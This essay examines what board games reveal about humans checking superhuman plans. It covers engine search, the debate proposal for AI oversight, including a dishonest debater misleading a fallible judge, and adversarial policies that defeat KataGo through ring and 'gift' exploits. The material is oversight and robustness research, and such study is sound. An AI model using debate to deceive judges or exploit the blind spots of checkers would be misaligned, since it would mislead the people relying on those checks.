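# What board games can and cannot show about explaining superhuman plans

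## What can a player check when an engine recommends a move?

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Engines for chess and for Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory, have been superhuman for years, meaning they reliably beat the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The gap has since become hard to measure. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, point out that rating it on the human scale would require a person to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

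Players still use engines as advisers. They look up the engine's move and try to find out why it is good. This interests people who study how to keep advanced AI under human control, because they face a harder version of the same situation. A capable AI proposes a plan, which is a set of actions to reach a goal in the real world, and a less capable person, the reviewer, has to accept, change or reject it before anyone carries it out. How much the reviewer can learn from chess players depends on which features of chess let a player question the engine.

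### How an engine arrives at a move

Programmers call the core of the method minimax. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −2 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to +0.4 and +0.2. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −2 despite the chance of +3, the second is worth +0.2, and White should play the second. An engine applies the same reasoning many moves deep. When White is to move, a position is worth as much as the best position White can reach from it. When Black is to move, it is worth as much as the position Black can reach that is worst for White. The engine searches many sequences of moves and replies, called lines. Where the search stops, a separate part of the program, the evaluation, scores the position, and the engine passes these scores back up the lines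 to the move under consideration.

A chess player has twenty legal moves in the starting position and usually many more later on, so Stockfish's developers estimate that a complete search would get no further than eight or perhaps ten half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). The engine therefore discards branches that look poor and extends those that look important, such as checks. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 looked at about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, or roughly 640 million positions in all. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The developers acknowledge that, because it discards branches, the engine can miss a short forced mate that a complete search would have found.

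The engine's final output is terse. In a sample session in lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the engine searches 977 positions from the opening position in two milliseconds, then prints a recommended move, a score of 28 hundredths in White's favour, and the expected line of play. The output includes no reasons for the move. Chess websites add the familiar labels "blunder" and "brilliant" themselves.

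The score is also harder to interpret than it looks. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage of roughly one pawn, but since version 15.1 Stockfish has used it to mean a 50 per cent chance of winning. The developers fitted that scale to games Stockfish played against itself, so it describes play between two equally strong engines. If a club player takes over a +1 position against a human opponent, their chance of winning may be much higher or lower than 50 per cent.

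The way engines get their evaluations has also changed, which matters to anyone who hopes to find reasons for a move in them. Developers used to write the evaluation by hand. Deep Blue's was a weighted sum of 8,000 terms, which its builders tuned on thousands of expert games with the help of grandmasters, according to Epstein (2022), *Playing for More than the Win*. Stockfish's "classical" evaluation also used chess concepts chosen by experts, as its developers explain in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The newer method is to have a neural network learn the scoring from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand.

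DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, without human games. It started by playing random moves against itself and adjusted its network after each game according to the result, with a loss counting −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, trained on Go in the same way, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Stockfish combines a neural network with a traditional search. For Stockfish 19, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had first rescored with a network from Leela, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They had deleted Stockfish's handwritten evaluation in August 2023. By then, according to the Stockfish help page *Syzygy tablebases*, the engine was about 250 rating points weaker with that evaluation than with the network, a gap at which the stronger side should score around 80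 per cent.

I don't think the record shows that engines used to be explainable and no longer are, or at least not so simply.

Epstein observes that Deep Blue could at best have explained a move by listing all 8,000 features and weights, perhaps with some lower-scoring alternatives. Chinook, the program Jonathan Schaeffer's team used to prove that checkers is a draw under perfect play, could report only that a better move existed. Handwritten evaluation terms have names that a person can read, which helps somewhat, but players who doubt a move have always learned more by examining the lines of play than by examining the evaluation.

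### Three conditions, and a move worth doubting

Looking at the lines works because of three features of board games:

1. Fixed and known rules. Everyone concerned can tell which actions are open in a given position and exactly what position each one produces, and none of this changes along the way.
2. An agreed objective. Both players and the builders of the engine accept the same test of the final result, and the test gives the same answer whoever applies it.
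3. Cheap checking by playing out. The player can return to the position, put in a different move, and continue with strong play on both sides until the rules or a clear advantage settle the result. This costs next to nothing and leaves the real game untouched.

To check a move by playing out the position, a player needs the rules to continue the game and the objective to judge the result. She also needs strong play on demand, which the rules and objective don't supply. A club player in 1950 had the same rules and objective as one today, but she had no grandmaster available to answer every "what if".

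A position from a programmers' tutorial, *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021), illustrates these conditions. White has a rook and six pawns against Black's rook and two pawns. White's king is in the corner on h1, Black's king is in the open on f4, and it is Black's turn. Stockfish took 40 milliseconds to report that Black can force mate in three, starting by moving the king to g3.

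A player may well object that the king move gives no check, captures nothing and abandons a pawn on e4, and ask why Black doesn't give check immediately by moving the rook to d1. Her question calls for a contrastive explanation, an explanation of why one option is better than a named alternative. She can get most of the answer by trying the rook move. White's king moves to g2, where it is out of check and guards g3. Black then no longer has the mate in three, which is a serious loss for a side that is four pawns down.

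So she takes the moves back and tries the king move. Now Black threatens mate with the check on d1, because the black king on g3 covers g2 and h2, the only squares White's king could escape to. Only two white replies delay the mate. White's rook can take the abandoned pawn so that it can block on e1; Black then checks, White blocks, and Black captures the rook with mate. Or White's rook can attack Black's from d6, but Black takes it and mates a move later. With an engine supplying White's replies, this takes a few seconds, and at the end the player does not have to trust the engine, because she can see that the king is mated.

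Most doubts about engine moves are harder to settle. The player tries her alternative, follows the line for a dozen moves, and finds a score of +0.3 where the engine's move gave +0.9. Both scores come from the engine whose judgement she was questioning. She has still learned something, because later positions are often simpler and she may recognise what has gone wrong in them, but she has not proved from the rules of the game that her move is worse. Easy checks can therefore give her either a proof she can verify herself or only a test of whether the engine's judgements are consistent.

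### The same doubt about a traffic scheme

Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre. An adviser proposes closing two bridges to private traffic and giving the lanes to buses. A doubtful councillor would rather charge drivers to enter the centre.

The councillor has no fixed rules to help her name an alternative or work out the reply to it. The chess player chose from a short list of legal moves, but the councillor's charge could vary by hour, exempt residents, apply only to lorries, or come with a new car park at the edge of town, and a court or a new government may forbid some of these options halfway through. Drivers will respond by changing their routes, shops their delivery times and the bus company its fares, and no rulebook limits these responses or determines their effects. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, identifies the same difficulty for machines.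 AlphaZero plans by computing exactly what the board will look like after each move, which is trivial for a game and extremely hard for a street or a building.

Even with a traffic model's forecasts, she still has to decide which predicted outcome is better. Closing the bridge saves bus passengers nine minutes but reduces shopkeepers' trade, while the charge raises money but falls hardest on people who live where no bus goes. (The figures are invented, but the conflict is familiar.) She lacks an agreed objective, and a more accurate forecast would not supply one.

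Finally, she cannot take back a closure as a player takes back a move, so the city can never compare both schemes from the same starting point. A trial closure lasts months, costs money, loses votes, and may mislead, since drivers who know it is temporary have less reason to change their habits. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that the successes in games had all come in "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world".

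### Tame and wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) drew this contrast to explain why professional planning was disappointing the public. It argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, while social policy consists of "wicked" ones. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. A plural society also has no undisputed public good to measure solutions against, so people can judge a policy better or worse, but it can never be simply correct.

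The paper uses chess as a standard example of a tame problem, for three reasons that closely match the three conditions. First, the objective is clear, so a player looking for checkmate in five moves can tell when she has achieved it. Second, the rules are finite in number and cover every situation that can arise, whereas a planner has no such list of permissible operations. Third, a chess player can experiment without penalty, and a lost game seldom matters to anyone else, whereas a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it.

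Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem is checkmate in five, where the rules settle whether a solution is correct, as they do in the position with the king move to g3. Their contrast would be less sharp if they had chosen the task of finding a sound move on move fifteen of an ordinary game, because the rules don't directly show whether such a move is sound.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, published what amounts to a reply the same year, although he does not cite them. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics that people have expected of a well structured problem. There should be a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way of applying it. It should be possible to represent the problem's states, the moves between them and any relevant knowledge. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation should reflect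 the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this should take a feasible amount of computation.

Simon argues that chess is less well structured than it appears. It is well structured "in the small", while a player considers a single move, but ill structured "in the large", over a whole game. A "best move" exists in principle, but nobody can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate evaluation, which is only a prediction of what will happen in the real game. When the opponent plays something unexpected, the program has to calculate again, and it cannot undo moves on the actual board as it can in analysis.

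Simon finds the same pattern in work unlike chess. An architect begins with hardly any definite requirements, but at any given hour she is working on a specific problem, such as designing a heating system that must hold 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside. Simon also quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments each settled their own part and then bargained over the conflicts. He thinks problems become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver, and that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and fluid.

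Half a century of progress has strengthened part of this argument and dated another part. Simon's criteria are relative to the power of the solver, and he was writing when the best chess programs had "modest ability". Stockfish has made chess much better structured for anyone who has it running, but no better structured for the same person without it. This suggests treating rules and ease of checking as matters of degree. The councillor can have a single junction simulated quite reliably, even if she cannot do the same for the city.

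Simon wanted to know whether machines could handle ill structured problems with methods they already had. In his examples, someone is entitled to decide what counts as success: the architect has a client, and the battleship needs the Board's approval. Rittel and Webber wrote about cases where no such person exists, or where people dispute that person's right to decide. A larger memory and a faster search do not help with that, so Simon's argument blurs two of the three conditions but does little to resolve the disagreement over goals.

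### Taking the conditions away

This suggests a way to test any lesson about reviewing real plans that someone draws from engine explanations. A reader can state the lesson, identify the condition it depends on, and work out how much of the lesson still holds without that condition.

A player can test a move without understanding it by entering her own alternative and playing it out to see what happens. The councillor can't play out her alternative, but she can still ask the adviser what would go wrong with it. The question is useful because it forces the adviser to commit to something specific. But she has to judge the adviser's forecast on its merits, whereas the chess player could follow a line to mate.

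The conditions cannot always be removed one at a time, because removing the rules also makes it harder to play out a position. Sometimes, however, only one condition is missing in an ordinary chess game. A player who needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament has the usual rules and the usual engine, but her goal differs from the one the engine's score is based on. The engine may recommend a sharp move with good winning chances and some risk, and that move can be wrong for her even if every line she checks confirms that it is the strongest on the board.

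## How can a weak player judge a move that only a strong player could find?

A novice at Go cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good by looking at it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that she can still test the move by having two copies of AlphaZero play out the rest of the game against each other and then counting the score. If the side that made the move wins, she has a reason to accept it, even if she doesn't understand the move or any that followed.

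The authors worked at OpenAI and were less interested in Go than in questions that no rulebook covers. They proposed training AI systems on a game called debate, in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things as the winner. Since one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the authors think should be tested by experiment. Go is a convenient first case because the statements are moves and the judge only has to count the score.

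### One line through the tree

A made-up game, small enough to write out in full, shows why a novice can learn so much from one finished game. Black has two possible first moves, A and B. White replies, Black moves once more, and the players count their points. The numbers are Black's winning margin in points, so a minus sign means White wins.

| Black's first move | White's reply | Black's last move leads to |
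|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +5 or −20 |
| A | a2 | +12 or +8 |
| B | b1 | −3 or −10 |
| B | b2 | +30 or +2 |

White's replies to A are worth 5 and 12 to Black, and its replies to B are worth −3 and 30. Under minimax, each side chooses what is best for itself, so White picks the reply worth least to Black. That makes A worth +5 and B worth −3, so Black should play A.

The novice knows none of these numbers. She watches two strong players start from A. White replies a1, Black finds the right last move, and Black wins by 5. She has seen one ending out of eight, and its score is exactly A's value. A proof that A wins would also have to show her Black's winning answer to a2. Instead, she can infer that Black has one from White's choice not to play a2, because a strong White trying to defeat A would have played a2 if it worked.

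In this game, the shortcut leaves her one fewer ending to check. A game of twenty moves with two choices at each has about a million endings, and a complete proof that Black wins has to cover 1,024 of them, one for every way White can make ten choices. A single line is still only twenty moves long. If she also wants to know why Black shouldn't play B, she can ask for a second game that starts with that move, in which White replies b1 and Black loses by 3.

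The same procedure goes wrong with weak players. Suppose they start from B, and White overlooks b1 and plays b2, so Black wins by 30. Then they start from A, and Black makes a mistake on the last move and loses by 20. The novice counts both scores correctly but wrongly concludes that B is very good for Black and A is very bad. Irving and colleagues would use the same network for both debaters to make them about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may get away with lies that the other cannot refute.

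Equal strength doesn't quite solve the problem, though. Suppose both players are copies of one strong program that undervalues b1. Black chooses B, expecting to win by 30. White has the same blind spots as Black, so it misses the refutation, and the game ends as both copies predicted.

### How far the argument reaches in theory

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Computer scientists treat a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

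We can model the human judge as a feasible procedure H, which reads a statement and returns true or false. The class P contains the questions H can answer unaided. The class NP also contains those H can settle once someone supplies a solution to check, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. If a critic, Bob, can answer the proposer, Alice, then for a question q she has to find a solution x that survives every objection y he can raise (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

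According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she must give 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after at most seven splits she is claiming that some single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to check her addition and divide 91 by 7, without counting the primes himself.

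The theorem assumes a judge who has limited powers but never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The authors call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Real debaters would play well at best, and the authors describe the hope that good play is also mostly honest play as "far from a solid argument". The theorem therefore removes the objection that a judge's weakness must always limit what he can supervise, but it doesn't show how a fallible judge would fare.

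They ran one small experiment with a fallible judge, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. It averaged only 74.4 per cent when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to commit to a particular one in advance. The false claims that succeeded were concentrated on eights and nines, which suggests that a debater can find where a judge is easily misled.

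### What the argument borrows from Go

The argument relies on two features of Go besides its fixed rules and a result that anyone can count. An equally strong opponent is easy to get, since the owner of a program can copy it. The game is also deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

Irving and colleagues doubt that debate will work as smoothly where these features are missing. In their example of a debate about a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A single thread of argument is enough here because the choice depends on one fact. But many judgements depend on a dozen weak considerations. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the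 summary. They think this works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works otherwise.

They also worry about arguments that use concepts the judge doesn't have, or methods of reasoning that no human yet knows. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, and might fail even when it is. The Go novice doesn't have this problem, because she can see that Black's stones in the corner survived even though she may have no idea why.

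Chance causes a more technical difficulty. Halving the disputed stretch, which exposed Alice's false prime, also works for a long simulation, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step. But according to a footnote in the paper, this protocol works only if the simulation is deterministic. In backgammon, where players throw dice, a double six is an ordinary throw, but five in a row come up only about once in 60 million tries. If Alice may choose the dice when she simulates a game, every throw she reports will be possible, but the outcome can still be absurd.

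Fixing the random numbers before the debate begins makes the theorem hold again, but the authors think practical systems probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially where small changes have large effects. Bob could also respond with an equally plausible simulation that ends differently, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest simulation. The authors left the problem open, along with the question of how debate in words would go with human judges.

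### An opponent KataGo had never met

The novice's method can fail even in Go, which has all four features. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. KataGo is free and learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. On the board, it could make only the moves open to any player.

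Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, when KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won because KataGo passed too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones were enough to deprive KataGo of a large territory. Anyone could score the final position under those rules, but a person who had only seen human games might well have scored it differently.

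Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. This adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it continues to predict victory many moves after the position is lost. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the ring is captured.

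More search helped KataGo less than one might expect. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it explores before a move. At 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the adversary. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Playing online, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones.

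The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The argument from strong play depends on a strong White finding any refutation that exists, or at least any that a weaker player could find. But the adversary, a very weak player, had a refutation that KataGo had not learned to find by playing against itself.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*. Races in which two groups try to capture each other are common in Go, and self-play explores the ordinary kinds reasonably well. Rings of stones are rare in self-play and vary enormously. What the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over to them well enough, so it has many flaws in positions that people consider simple. Anyone who checks one of KataGo's moves by letting it play itself will therefore seldom see the kind of position in which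 it fails.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-written positions containing rings as starting points for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training against the improved versions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained an adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the previous round's adversary. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the vulnerability came from the standard type. The table gives the results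 of the main attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also reports the attack on the December 2023 version and adds the result at the higher search setting.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | first ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | first ring attack | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
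| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
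| KataGo in May 2024, with the new attacks added to training | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
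| Transformer program | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

With the defences, attackers generally needed more computing than before, and the separately trained adversary almost never won once the nine-round version searched at 4,096 visits. Still, that adversary was beating the nine-round version at 512 visits, and training it had taken less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its opponent. The nine-round version could defeat every earlier adversary in the series but remained vulnerable to the next one. People who study the various ring attacks find the differences between them subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. The network evidently hadn't learned the general idea that a human picks up from an example or two.

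In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This rule almost never matters, and KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. So although the rules were fixed and KataGo received them as an input, this rule had no effect on its judgement in the positions where the rule decided the game.

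It would be unfair to treat this as a refutation of debate. Irving and colleagues said that they did not design debate to solve robustness problems and expected it to need other methods alongside. Their theorem assumes perfect play, and KataGo does not play perfectly. They also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations to make lies easier to discover. The adversaries had a more limited form of access, since they could query KataGo's network, and they were rewarded for beating KataGo specifically. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. An opponent with the right incentive and access may therefore be much more informative than another expert.

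### Winning scores that lead nowhere

Chess engines have trouble with fortresses. A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has set up a barrier that the stronger side cannot break through, so the game is a draw no matter how many extra pieces the stronger side has.

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses a position in which White can capture Black's queen with a knight. Every leading engine of the time chose this capture. Black then recaptures and closes the position, and White can make no progress despite having a queen against a bishop. The engine Rybka put White's advantage at about 6.8 pawns whether it searched two half-moves ahead or twenty. White could have won by leaving Black's queen alone and slowly bringing up the king and knight to win a pawn.

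Guid and Bratko got their idea from the flat score. In a winning position, the score should rise as the engine looks further ahead and gets closer to the win. If it stays high but stops rising, the win may not exist. They tested this on twelve known fortresses with Rybka and another engine, Houdini, and the scores levelled off in all twelve. A flat score is a helpful warning sign for someone who cannot judge the position herself, though twelve selected positions don't establish how often it gives a false alarm. Another of the paper's examples is a false alarm. The scores of the engine's preferred moves stay flat to a depth of twenty half-moves, but White can win by sacrificing two pawns.

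Both engines are long out of date, but the problem remains. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White's extra pieces can do nothing. Stockfish scores it as winning for White until the fifty-move rule is close to applying. Under that rule, a game may be drawn once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In a computer match described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Stockfish gave one position +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. The authors equate +3 with a chance of winning above 99 per cent. Stockfish's opponent was a version of Leela built on a transformer, the type of network that had failed to protect the Go program from ring attacks. The authors credit that design with evaluating such positions better.

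Search is poorly suited to recognizing that neither side can ever make progress. In its comments on a set of locked positions, *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that extra pieces make such a position harder to evaluate by calculation, because they add possible sequences of moves even when none of them achieves anything. Stockfish's developers also have little incentive to fix the problem. According to a comment on the Stockfish essay, they accept a change only after it has passed a series of games in which the engine plays itself. Fortresses are rare, and detecting them has historically not improved the engine's play enough to justify the extra complexity.

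When an engine shows a clear advantage in a fortress that is really a draw, a weak player can often catch the mistake by playing on until the rules end the game. This works only if the defence holds. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives a position in which White is hopelessly behind and can draw only by sacrificing more pieces to lock the board. People can find this, but a computer plays the wrong move and loses. A novice who let an engine defend that position would see Black win and wrongly conclude that White's position had been lost from the start.

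### What a finished game certifies

Once the novice has counted the score, she knows that these moves beat the opposition they met. If that opposition was good at finding mistakes in this kind of position, she may also have good evidence that the moves were sound. But she may not know why they worked. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but struggles to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in front of her. Not knowing why the moves worked may not matter if the novice only has to accept or reject the first move, but it does matter if she wants to change something on move thirty or use the same idea in another game.

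Success against one opponent is also weak evidence of success against the next. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for the computer card game Legends of Code and Magic. The agents were closely matched when they played each other, but 28 points apart when each faced a program that had learned to exploit it. The authors ran that test only once for each defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the much larger record in Go. The novice would therefore learn little from a third copy of AlphaZero. She would do better to ask for an opponent trained to beat the first copy, and to treat a win against that opponent as provisional, since someone could train another.

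## How have explanations of engine moves been tested?

A novice who asks why a move works, and not only whether it won, may get a reason that sounds convincing but is false, or one that is true but doesn't help them play. To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers need an answer key, a source of correct moves or verdicts for marking what people do after hearing an explanation. The only infallible answer key in chess is the tablebase, which records perfect play for every position with a particular small set of pieces.

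### A perfect table and a patient specialist

A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It first lists every position in which one side is checkmated. Then it finds the positions from which a player can move into one of these, then the positions in which every move by the opponent leads to one of those, and repeats these two steps until it finds no new wins. The remaining positions are draws. For any position, the finished table gives the result under best play and, if there is a win, how many moves it takes.

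In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built such a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. It showed that the bishops generally win, although the win can take as many as 66 moves. Human players had no worked-out method for winning. Since 1851 they had believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a set-up near a corner that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published.

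Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, wanted to know whether a specialist could master the ending from a perfect record of how to play it, without a teacher, since no teacher had the skill. John Roycroft, an authority on composed endgames and founder of the magazine *EG*, took on the task. He could look up the right move in any position and the consequences of a wrong one. *Expert Against Oracle* (1988) describes his attempt. He made progress with parts of the ending but did not master it.

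Roycroft had a nearly ideal answer key, but he had to find the reasons behind the moves himself. He could see that one bishop move won in 40 and another in 43, but the table didn't include any explanation of why the first was faster. One man's difficulty with one ending doesn't prove that nobody could do better.

Michie had already described this difficulty with the term "human window". People can use a method for playing an ending only if they can both remember it and carry it out. A table of over a hundred million positions is too large to memorise, even though using it takes only one look-up, while a searching engine requires too much calculation, even though its instructions are short. Methods in the window fall between these extremes. School arithmetic is one example, since a child memorises the products up to ten times ten and a short procedure for everything larger. Nobody had found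 such a method for the two bishops, and a short one may not exist.

The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success with Thompson's tables. He wrote *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992), on rook and pawn against rook, *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994) and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings* (1995). He used the tables to find instructive positions, correct older analysis, and work out ideas that a player could remember, without trying to reduce a whole table to rules. He could also check each idea against the table before publishing it. His books are evidence that a strong player can extract teachable knowledge from a table of perfect play when he is free to choose which parts to teach. But they are not an experiment, and they don't show how well his readers went on to play.

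### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

No tablebase covers a middlegame with thirty pieces on the board, so studies of explanations there have to use an engine as the answer key. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero uses concepts that human players lack and whether those players can learn them.

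The first step was to find an idea without knowing what to look for. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network turns it into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights for such a list, with the weighted sum running higher where the concept is present. They took the line AlphaZero preferred in a position and a worse line from the same search, and looked for weights v that satisfy

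v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and the worse line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights pass this test, so they chose the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero.

Most candidate concepts found this way are useless because they restate something familiar or apply to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished version in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter rejected 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was new. They tried to reconstruct each remaining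 concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit. This filter rejected 27.1 per cent of those left. Out of a thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

One surviving concept appears in a position where a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural move by ordinary principles. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5 and retreats it to e3 after a black pawn attacks it by advancing to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's shelter. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. That sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

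Schut and colleagues wrote that explanation themselves, and they warn that it may not capture the concept fully. They also acknowledge that it may not be immediately clear what this position shares with others under the same concept. They taught the grandmasters only by example, to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong.

The four players were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

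| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 right out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

That is encouraging, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error can't be right. With gains on eight concepts, losses on two and that average, it has to be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the printed figure suggests.

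The design also leaves open what the players learned. All four went through the same three phases, with no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games or just came back for a second set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for strange, complicated moves in general. They think experienced champions are less open to this than weaker players would be, which is plausible but untested. They did run a comparison for the machine student, and copies trained on random AlphaZero positions improved much less than copies trained on a concept. They describe the human part of the study as a proof of concept.

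The study also used AlphaZero's moves both to teach the grandmasters and to score their answers, so a grandmaster who found a different but equally strong move would have received no credit. The study therefore measures how far people can learn to choose the moves AlphaZero would, which is close to playing better but not quite the same.

### Plans that a player has to use

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested written explanations by scoring the results of following them. They gave a player a chess puzzle and a written plan, let the player try to carry out the plan, and had Stockfish score the final position from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a level position. A helpful plan should leave the player in a better position than she would have reached without one.

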